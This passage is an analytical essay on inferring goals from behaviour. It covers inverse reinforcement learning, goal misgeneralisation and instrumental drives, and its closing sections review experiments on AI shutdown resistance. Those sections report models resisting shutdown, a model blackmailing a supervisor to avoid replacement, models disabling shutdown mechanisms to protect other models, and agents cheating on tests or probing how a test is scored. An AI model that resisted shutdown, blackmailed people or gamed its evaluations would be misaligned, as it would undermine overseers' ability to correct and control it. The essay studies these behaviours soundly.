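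Thornley thinks completeness is the weakest point. Suppose that a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and doesn't prefer one to the other. If she were indifferent between them, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, but she may well not. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with such gaps violates completeness.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. The woman has the egg and a dollar, and the trader offers her the album for both. He then offers her the egg, without the dollar, for the album. She has no preference either way in each trade, so she might accept both and lose a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that she can protect herself with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone. This never requires her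 to act against a preference, because she didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards from them. If she doesn't know what is coming, her loss may be due to ignorance rather than a fault in her preferences.

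Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three assume completeness. So if the woman can safely keep her gap, those arguments don't apply to her either. Some critics think Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They may be right, but his policy is still a good reason to think that agents with gaps don't have to lose out.

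Thornley says that an agent with gaps can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser, while Shah says that anything can, but they are talking about different functions. Thornley's assigns one number to the egg and another to the album, and no such numbers can capture the woman's attitude to them with and without the dollar. Shah's covers her entire history, including what she has already refused, so it can give the top score to whatever she does. We would learn something about her from the first kind of function, but she may not have one.

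Selection has probably pushed people's preferences towards coherence unevenly. A forager who walked all day between three trees because each looked better than the last would have gone hungry, so selection would have tended to remove cycles like that. Being unable to rank her dead mother's necklace against a good knife would have harmed her much less, as long as she didn't trade one for the other and then accept something worse than what she started with.

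## Inferring a goal from behaviour

At dinner, a man's friend makes fun of him. The man shouts at his friend and apologises an hour later. We could try to find out what he wanted by looking for a goal that explains what he did. Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to a policy, while in the inverse problem an observer tries to recover the reward function from behaviour.

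Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to find reward functions from which machines could learn to act successfully. The method works well for some purposes. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and then improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent (Rawat and Rust, 2026). The man at dinner is a harder case than a driver, because many people would say that his anger made him do something he didn't want to do.

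### What more observation can settle

Suppose for now that the man always does whatever is best according to his own reward function, and that the observer knows what each action leads to. Many reward functions will still fit his behaviour.

Some differences between reward functions that fit the same behaviour are harmless, because the unit and zero point of a reward function are as arbitrary as those of a utility function. More observation can't reveal these differences.

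A reward of zero for everything also fits the man's behaviour, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, and so does a constant utility function. If he may break ties however he likes, no observation can rule either out. To settle on one answer, Ng and Russell chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but it adds no evidence about the man.

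A less obvious ambiguity comes from moving rewards between one moment and the next. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its weight with each step of delay, and a quarrel lasts one step. An observer could give the man 9 extra points for any action that starts a quarrel and take 10 points away from whatever he does next. The two changes cancel, because

9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0,

so the same plans are best as before. Yet the new reward function describes a man who enjoys starting quarrels and pays for it afterwards, while the old one may describe a man who doesn't enjoy them at all. Computer scientists call this *potential shaping*. As long as the consequences of his actions stay the same, it remains possible however much data the observer has, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

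Changing the consequences can reveal the difference. Suppose the friend is wearing headphones and can't hear the man shout, so shouting doesn't start a quarrel. Under the altered reward function, the man would gain 9 points by shouting and never lose the 10, so he should shout. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different consequences can determine their rewards up to a constant.

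Another method, common among economists, is to assume the value of one action in each situation. If saying nothing is always worth zero, the altered reward function is wrong, because it deducts 10 points when the man says nothing in a quarrel. Rawat and Rust warn that a mistaken assumption like this can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new situation.

We also can't be sure what the man believed. He may have shouted because he expected his friend to back down. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world can't be determined from its behaviour. Observers can sometimes infer beliefs if they already know the goal. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players. We can assume that the players want to win, so we can infer what they believe about their chances from their choice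 of serve.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people do what is best by their own standards. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is a reward function *R*. The other is a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the policy is π, then

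*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer has to work backwards from π to the right pair. To simplify the problem, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the man would do in situations that never arise. Watching him for longer can't help, because the observer can already predict everything he will do.

They first prove that any reward function fits any policy π if we choose a suitable planner, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. For example, the man might care only about collecting stamps but have a planner that makes him shout when mocked and apologise when calm, whatever he cares about.

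Three pairs of planner and reward function fit every policy. For the man at dinner, they are:

- *Indifferent*: everything is worth zero to him, and his planner produces the shout and the apology regardless.
- *Greedy*: he gets 1 point for shouting when mocked, 1 point for apologising when calm, and nothing for any other action. His planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *Anti-greedy*: he loses 1 point for each of those actions and nothing for any other. His planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

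All of these are consistent with everything the man does, though nobody would accept any of them as an account of him. The greedy pair is a version of the construction that made the broken thermostat a perfect maximiser. The uncertainty has practical consequences. Suppose a mediator wants to help the man get what he wants but can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever she does, her result will fall short of the best one under some reward function by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

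### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. To examine whether this preference would eliminate the absurd pairs, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Whatever the sensible account of the man is, suppose the shortest program for it is 10,000 bits long. A short extra instruction applies the planner to the reward function, which yields the policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into one of the three absurd pairs. For the greedy pair, that instruction is "give 1 point for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else". If the two instructions together take 100 bits, each absurd pair needs at most 10,100 bits. So the absurd pairs can't be much more complex than the sensible one.

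The absurd pairs could be much simpler than the sensible one, because they need no information about which actions are mistakes. The sensible pair has to record how far anger distorts each of the man's decisions, and the same for every other bias he has. Armstrong and Mindermann mention *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that difference.

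This last step is a conjecture, and the result depends on it more than the title of their paper suggests. A standard way of preferring simplicity is to halve a theory's probability for each extra bit of length. If the absurd pairs were 20 bits longer than the sensible one, they would be about a million times less probable, and a preference for simplicity would be enough to rule them out in practice. The proof doesn't exclude this, because it only shows that the difference is no larger than some constant. Their reasons for thinking that the sensible pair is in fact longer are plausible but informal. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is very short, but its designer would already need to know which pair was sensible.

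The other part of the result doesn't need the conjecture. For any pair of planner and reward function, we can reverse the reward function and also reverse the planner, so that the new planner does what the original would have done for the opposite goal. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same. Suppose the sensible account is that the man values his friendship, pursues it when he is calm, and acts against it when he is angry. The reversed account is that he wants to hurt his friend, pursues this effectively when he is angry, and acts against it when he is calm by apologising. Each account is the other with two minus signs added, so they are about equally simple, and we have no general reason to expect the true one to be shorter.

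### Three readings of the quarrel

Some people suspect that an angry outburst shows what someone really wants, and the reversed account is one version of this suspicion. Others think that anger is a lapse, or that it serves a longer-term purpose. These readings lead to different expectations if we pair each with its most natural planner.

| | He wanted to hurt | Anger disrupted his aims | Anger served deterrence |
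|---|---|---|---|
| What he values | His friend's distress | The friendship | Not being mocked again |
| What anger does | Removes his restraint | Makes him act against his own wishes | Makes his threat believable |
| Why he apologises | To avoid the consequences | To repair the damage | His friend has got the message |
| Regret in private | Only about what it cost him | About the shouting itself | Little, if the mockery stops |
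| Precautions beforehand | None | Leaves the room, drinks less | None, since a reputation for temper is useful |
| Choices when calm | Hurts his friend if nobody will know | Avoids hurting him | Hurts him only if this prevents mockery |
| Bodily arousal | He may hurt his friend without it | The more aroused he is, the more he shouts, whatever it achieves | It rises most when his friend might mock him again |

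Suppose the man writes in his diary that he is ashamed of shouting, leaves the room the next time he feels his temper rising, and never hurts his friend when he is calm. Most of us would conclude that anger disrupted his aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because all of this behaviour is part of his policy, and a different account of his aims can fit it if we also change the planner.

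For example, he could say that good manners stop the man from pursuing what he wants when he is calm, and that he leaves the room for the same reason. To reject this, we have to assume that people's calm choices are a better guide to what they want than their angry ones. That is usually reasonable, but a woman who has calmly put up with bad treatment for years may recognise how much she minds it only when she loses her temper.

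To infer the man's goal from his regret, we also have to assume that he means it. An apology to his friend might be a tactic, though that is less likely if he writes the same words in a diary. If we accept that his regret is sincere and that he knows what he wanted, we can conclude that he didn't want to hurt his friend. But a rule for when to trust regret would have to account for who is listening, what the person stands to gain, and how well he knows himself, and we would have to supply much of that rule ourselves.

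Physiology is different because it isn't part of his policy. It could show that his heart was racing when he shouted, but we would still need to know whether the arousal interfered with his plans or gave him the energy to carry them out. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a poker player called Alice, whose decision to stay in with a very strong hand is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better than Bob's. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But brains don't have labelled variables, and even in a program this works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

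*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier, informal statement of the result, gives an even simpler example. A machine presses one button until somebody flips a switch, and then it presses another. The switch might override what the machine wants, free it to do what it wanted all along, or change what it wants. People describe anger in all three ways. A reader replied that the machine, like a retractable pen, doesn't want anything. That is a fair point about the machine, which has no model of what its actions achieve, but it is less helpful for the man, who does have aims, even if we can't tell which of his actions serve them.

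### Why evolution does not settle it

We could try to choose between the readings by asking what anger evolved to do. If human behaviour was well suited to the ancestral environment, people's apparent biases might be good solutions to ancestral problems. We could then treat the man's planner as roughly optimal for that environment and infer his reward function from his behaviour. If anger is a way of bargaining for better treatment, as Sznycer and colleagues think, his shouting would count as deterrence.

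Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach and reject it. They think it would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". Selection favours planners that increase fitness, so an evolved planner will be good at getting a person what he wants only where getting it also increased his ancestors' fitness. In Robson and Samuelson's model, for example, selection favours false expectations of happiness, so an observer who assumed that people's planners served their happiness would misjudge what they wanted.

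The method would also be wrong about the couple on the pill. If we assumed that their goals matched fitness, and that their behaviour would have been a good strategy for pursuing those goals in the ancestral environment, we would conclude that they wanted children and were failing to have them.

Evolution can still provide some evidence about planners. If anger evolved for bargaining, it should change what the man notices, how he judges risks and how much he cares about winning. But an observer then has to decide whether caring more about winning is a change in his reward function, in which case he got what he wanted when his friend fell silent, or a distortion by his planner, in which case he made a mistake. The observer can't decide this just from knowing that the man's ancestors benefited from the change.

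### Treating mistakes as noise

Most practical methods make a simpler assumption about the planner. They treat people as *noisily rational*, meaning they can choose any option but are more likely to choose better ones. In the standard version, the probability of each option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. This excludes a reward of zero for everything, because someone with that reward function would choose at random. The standard version also predicts behaviour well in some settings. Rawat and Rust report that a model of this kind correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths that taxi drivers in Pittsburgh took.

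The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the man shouts on 7 of the 10 occasions when his friend mocks him, and regrets it every time. If the observer counts only how he responds to mockery, noisy rationality implies that shouting is worth more to him than keeping calm, by

ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

units. If he shouts on 70 occasions out of 100, the estimate stays the same and the observer becomes more confident in it. More data makes the problem worse, because the model has no way to represent a man who usually does what he doesn't want to do.

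Researchers can add particular biases to the model, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. This helps if they include the right bias. They can also try to learn the planner instead of specifying it. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes training a neural network to represent the planner while inferring the reward function from simulated human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call a similar method promising, but that method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit, so it still depends on an assumption about how rational people are.

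*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and proposes learning from tasks where the rewards are known. We might pay the man to play a card game, insult him halfway through, and measure how much money his anger costs him. We could then use what we learned about his planner to interpret the quarrel. This is a good way to get evidence about planners, but it assumes that he still wanted the money after the insult, and that anger affects his friendships the same way it affects his card games.

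### How people read each other

The man's friends would probably agree that he lost his temper and was sorry about it. People often agree on such judgements, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. For example, almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias, not as a desire to pay prices close to the last number heard.

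Good predictions don't show that our readings of each other are right. The man's wife says that he will be sorry in the morning, and he is. But both accounts fit his whole policy, so the reversed one predicts the same apology. Her success shows that she knows what he does in the morning, but not that she has correctly divided his behaviour into wishes and mistakes.

A better reason to trust her is that she is a similar kind of creature to him. She has shouted at people herself and regretted it. If his planner works like hers, her own experience is evidence about it. The similarity is also an assumption, but it is much more plausible than the assumption that his planner reverses all his goals.

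Agreement between people also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite experiments on a famous gambling puzzle, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values. So people share enough assumptions to rule out the absurd pairs, but perhaps not enough to agree on whether an outburst was a lapse or a justified warning.

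One reader of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested a weaker assumption, that people learn. Suppose a small child repeatedly chooses between eating a cupcake and a cricket. At first she sometimes eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. We can infer that she prefers cupcakes without assuming that she chose well at the start. Similarly, if the man shouts less each year, he probably doesn't want to shout. This seems more realistic than noisy rationality, but it assumes that learning brings people closer to what they want.

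### What experiments can add

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines learners for whom that requirement can fail. Its simulated users choose repeatedly between options and learn from successes and failures, but some misperceive the results. The observer sees their choices but never the results.

Suppose that shouting stops the mockery 40 per cent of the time, but the man remembers half of his failures as successes. It will seem to him to work

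0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7,

or 70 per cent of the time. If he misremembers the results of his other options in the same way, he will behave exactly like an unbiased man in a world where each option really works as often as it seems to. Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can tell these two men apart from their choices, however long they watch. In their simulations, several statistical methods did no better than tossing a coin.

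The observer can then intervene by making one option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user soon gives it up. A user with confirmation bias, who discounts failures more heavily the more confident he is, keeps choosing it. After 16 forced failures, the observer could separate the two types well. This took 27 rounds if the observer had to wait for users to choose the option themselves. The method doesn't work for every bias. For example, forced failures don't expose a user who sees every failure correctly and only overlooks some of his successes.

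In the man's case, his friend could stop backing down when he shouts. If the man was using anger as a deterrent and learns normally, he should eventually stop shouting. If he carries on, he may have a confirmation bias about how well shouting works, or he may be unable to control his temper. The experiment can only distinguish between explanations the observer has thought of, and Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the class of models they assume. They also acknowledge that their simulations do not show how people behave and that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users.

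*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents who respond to each other, as the man and his friend do. Suppose the friend is equally likely to be kind or unkind, and the man has to choose his tone before he knows which. We can then learn from his choices only how much he values each tone on average across the two cases. To learn how much he values a harsh tone towards an unkind friend, we would need to watch him while his friend's habits change.

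*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a test for whether a person chooses well given what they know but finds attention costly. An observer who has seen the person in at least two environments can check whether any combination of utility function and cost of attention would explain their choices. If no combination would, the person isn't this kind of planner. Otherwise, the observer gets a set of possible utility functions, assuming the person is this kind of planner.

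*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) presents a method for inferring a reward function from people who may all be making mistakes. Many reward functions fit their behaviour, including one that values everything equally. To choose between them, the method compares their behaviour with behaviour that the observer knows or assumes to be substantially worse. We might assume that the man at dinner would be much worse off if he never spoke to his friend again. This is reasonable, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need.

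All of these methods also assume that there is a reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges this, on the grounds that people have limited powers of thought, hold values that they can't weigh against each other, and often construct their preferences as they go. The man may not have decided how much his friendship mattered compared with his dignity until he had to choose whether to apologise. In that case, his apology shows what he came to want, and there may be no answer to what he wanted when he shouted.

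## Specified and learned objectives in artificial agents

Engineers write down an objective for an artificial agent, which nobody does for a person. It may be a reward function, a *loss* (a number that training tries to make as small as possible) or an instruction in plain English. We still can't tell what the agent pursues just by reading this objective, because what the designers want, what they write down and what the trained agent pursues can all differ.

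The engineer's rule for the cleaning robot didn't mention the vase, so a robot that breaks it to reach a dusty corner still scores well. The fault there is in the rule. Suppose instead that every house in training had dark floors and pale dust, and that in a new house the robot spends all day scrubbing a white tile. It scores almost nothing, and this could happen even if the engineer had written a perfect rule.

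Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the two problems separate names in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. *Outer alignment* means getting the written objective to match what the programmers want, and *inner alignment* means getting the trained system's own objective to match the written one. They say a system has its own objective only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on a criterion it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it has no objective of its own because its designer did the searching. Similarly, training gives every network a selected function, but not necessarily a represented goal. The robot scrubbing the tile may have the goal of removing pale spots, or it may have only a reflex, like the robot that shot at anything blue.

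### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

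An agent can fail in this way and still collect many coins, because the coin is often in its path. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

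The agent could learn to look for coins. Langosco and colleagues found that it did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reported another replication, in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere. In the original training levels, an agent that sought coins would have earned the same reward as one that ran right.

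The agent had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching coins, but the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level whether or not there was a coin there, and they peaked just before the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been seeking the place with the highest estimates, it would have stopped at the wall, but it kept running right and passed through on all 114 occasions. The critic's estimates are the closest thing to a utility function in this agent, yet using them to predict where it would stop would have given the wrong answer every time.

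In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys helped the agent score. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Langosco and colleagues compare this with people caring more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. They expect agents to learn a proxy like this when it is easier to learn than the real objective or gives more frequent feedback. They don't claim that their agents search through plans, so the experiments show that an agent trained with a correct reward can behave in ways that don't maximise it, but not that the agent represents the goal its behaviour suggests.

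### How far training resembles evolution

The comparison with evolution is older than these experiments. Langosco and colleagues trace it to online discussions in 2016, and its best-known version is by Hubinger and colleagues. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to the training process and the human brain to the trained system, which has objectives other than inclusive fitness. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that this can happen.

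That much does carry over to training. A process can score agents on one thing, keep the best, and end up with agents that pursue something else. The comparison also helps explain when the difference will show. It appears when two things that used to go together are separated, as when saccharin provided sweetness without calories, or when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the right-hand end of the level.

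The comparison is a much weaker guide to how training works. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, criticises its use to predict a sudden jump in what AI systems can do. People who make this prediction argue that evolution built brains that improved much faster than evolution could improve them, and that training will produce AI systems that outpace training in the same way. Pope objects that animals learned a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it was lost when they died, and selection only slightly changed the mix of genes in the next generation. Human abilities grew quickly once people could pass on what they had learned. Training changes the network itself and keeps the changes, so there is no similar loss of learning to make up for.

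Pope's argument is about abilities, but the difference he describes matters for goals too. Selection could affect what people want only through genes that build a brain, which then acquires many of its wants from experience. An update in training directly changes the connections that determine the agent's actions. A closer parallel compares selection to an engineer choosing a reward function, and a human lifetime to the training run. Singh, Lewis and Barto set up their grid world this way. If we use that parallel, people's indifference to gene copies is weak evidence about how far a trained network's goals will depart from its reward.

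Unlike natural selection, engineers can also inspect a network and add training situations in which the proxy and the objective differ. Foragers evolved without exposure to the contraceptive pill, but the CoinRun experimenters could fix most of the problem by moving a few coins during training. Engineers still have to know which situations to add.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that Pope goes too far when he rules out evolution as evidence about the pace of AI development. It argues that if we dismissed every historical comparison whose mechanism we understood and found not to apply directly to AI, we would have to dismiss almost all of them. That is a reasonable point about forecasting, but the comparison matters less for the question of goals than it did in 2019, because the coin game shows, without any need for analogy, a trained network departing from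 a correct reward.

### What reward does to an agent

The coin game also casts doubt on the common assumption that an agent trained with rewards will try to get rewards. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward shapes the agent during training but need not produce an agent that seeks reward.

The arithmetic of a very simple learner shows how this can happen. Suppose that an agent moves right with probability *p*, which depends on a single adjustable number θ:

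*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

At first θ is 0, so *p* is 1/2. In the simplest version of a method called *policy gradient*, each time the agent moves right the training program increases θ by

learning rate × reward × (1 − *p*).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 10, θ rises by 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, and *p* rises to about 0.62. With a reward of 0, θ does not change. After many such updates, the agent nearly always moves right. The reward affected θ, but the agent never observed the reward and contains no record of it. If the engineer deletes the reward function, the agent will keep moving right.

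Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. A reward optimizer trained with rewards for eating pizza would give up the pizza to get the reward, but Turner expects training to produce agents that choose the pizza. The reward would then explain these agents' habits without being their goal, much as the survival of sugar-eating ancestors explains why people like sweet things even though it isn't what they aim for.

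Turner later added that the essay is about "model-free" policy-gradient methods, such as the one used for the CoinRun agent, which don't themselves build a model to predict rewards. Such a method could still produce an agent that learns to predict its rewards and plan for them, if doing so earned more reward in training. For example, an agent trained on thousands of unrelated tasks might do best by working out how each one is scored. Turner's argument is therefore a reason not to assume that agents will seek reward, but it doesn't rule out that some will. Some language models cheat on programming tests, for example by copying in the expected answers. To tell whether they seek reward, we would still need to know whether they would give up passing the test for a higher reward.

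The word "reward" is ambiguous for people too. De Font Reaulx points out in slides that reward in a natural agent is supposed to be both a signal that the agent learns from, simple enough to be innate, and something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. If Turner is right about artificial agents, the signal an agent learns from need not be what it tries to achieve.

### Drives that come from having a goal

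In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used "drive" in a different sense from hunger or thirst. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument that rational agents with very different goals will tend to adopt some of the same subgoals, including self-preservation, because these make success more likely. Acquiring resources is another such subgoal, since money, energy and computing power help with most tasks.

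A drive of this kind needs no emotion and no history of selection. A traveller abroad guards her passport because she needs it to get home. She need not feel anything about it, and her ancestors gained nothing from guarding passports. Once she is home, she forgets about it. A derived drive should disappear along with the goal it serves, whereas hunger can persist when eating no longer serves any purpose.

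Suppose the cleaning robot can plan, has 100 patches left to clean, and can block its own off switch. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will turn it off before it cleans any of them. If it blocks the switch, the chance is 10 per cent. It can expect to clean

0.5 × 100 = 50

patches if it leaves the switch alone and

0.9 × 100 = 90

if it blocks it. Blocking the switch is worth 40 points, although the engineer never gave a point for staying on. A robot that sorted books would have the same reason to block its switch.

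Elliott Thornley, who disputed the coherence theorems, has proved a more general result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out the six assumptions behind it, one of which is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone pressing it. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

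This result does not apply to an agent that does care about tampering. If the robot lost 50 points for touching its switch, it would leave the switch alone. Thorstad also describes his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when asked. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but the request changes his preference. An agent could likewise prefer to keep cleaning unless someone asks it to stop.

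Thorstad's further objection to the informal argument is that staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them together, particularly if it also cares about what people want. To get from Omohundro's claim to a threat to humanity, one would also have to show that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause a catastrophe, which would frustrate many goals. He is right that the conclusion depends on what else the agent values, but an agent with an unfinished task and no other relevant goals still has a reason to stay on.

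### Do language models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

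When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 per cent in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's resistance fell to 2 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* for a simpler explanation than a wish to survive, which is that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which to follow. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each version of the instructions, and counted the model as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. With the original instructions, it complied 7 per cent of the time. When they told it in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84 per cent. When they explained that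 shutdown took precedence over the maths and that it should keep running the command, it complied every time, even when they said they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The same clear instructions produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini.

Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89 per cent of those cases, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge. One of the investigators compared Gemini to an escape-room player who hears a voice say that taking the key will end the game early. The player may well assume that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

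In the most informative test, the shutdown request came after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original instructions. If they had valued survival for its own sake, they should have resisted here too. The result is good evidence against an independent survival drive in that setting, but it is also what we would expect from Omohundro's argument, since a model that has finished its task no longer needs to stay on.

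A reader of the DeepMind post similarly objected that the models apparently understood that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, and gave way only because they cared more about explicit instructions. An investigator replied that a goal taken from a prompt is much less worrying than one a model carries from one situation to the next, because the user can change the prompt. They disagree more about how dangerous a model with a goal taken from a prompt could be than about what the models did. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that their wording of the instructions might fail in a different environment. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well than theirs even in DeepMind's version of the test.

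Other experiments are harder to explain by conflicting instructions. Thorstad describes one in which researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The Anthropic researchers report, in a passage quoted by another reader of the DeepMind post, that most of the models they tested still used blackmail without an explicit goal, even when the replacement model had the same goals.

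Later research has not resolved this. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026 traced such behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing. This fits the ambiguity explanation but is harder to reconcile with the blackmail that Anthropic found without an explicit goal. Differences between the models or the scenarios might explain the conflict.

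Migliarini and colleagues tried to avoid conflicting instructions. They showed 23 models test scores for an existing AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. In each of 1,000 scenarios, every model answered once as the existing system and once as the replacement. A model's *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which it favoured keeping the existing system when playing that system, and favoured switching when playing the replacement. Thirteen models scored above 40 per cent, including Grok 4 Fast at 77.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 at 61.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 per cent.

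A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time. Migliarini and colleagues say this was extremely rare, so the pattern is not just noise. An explicit instruction to accept replacement reduced one model's rate from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent but did not eliminate the pattern. However, a model could produce the same pattern by arguing for whichever side it has been asked to play. The "self" it protects is a role the experimenters assigned a moment earlier, not the network producing the answers.

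Migliarini and colleagues compared the answers with those of a neutral judge and report that the inconsistency came mainly from models in the role of the existing system. This counts somewhat against the lawyer explanation, under which we would expect bias in both roles. They also say that their measure captures revealed preferences, not motives. A low score on it can be misleading too. With real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower test scores.

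Kahn describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which researchers gave seven models tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done faithfully. All seven sometimes protected the other model, and Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had worked well with that model before. The prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal. Omohundro's argument doesn't readily explain this, because saving another model doesn't help with the task of grading it. The researchers suggest possible explanations including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models. Dawn Song, who led the study, told Kahn that they don't know which is right.

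### Looking for an objective that someone has hidden

Investigators often have to infer motives from records alone. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged from the logs that the OpenAI agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face had mainly wanted to find out how their test was scored. That judgement may be right, but nobody can check it against a known answer, and the same behaviour can fit more than one goal.

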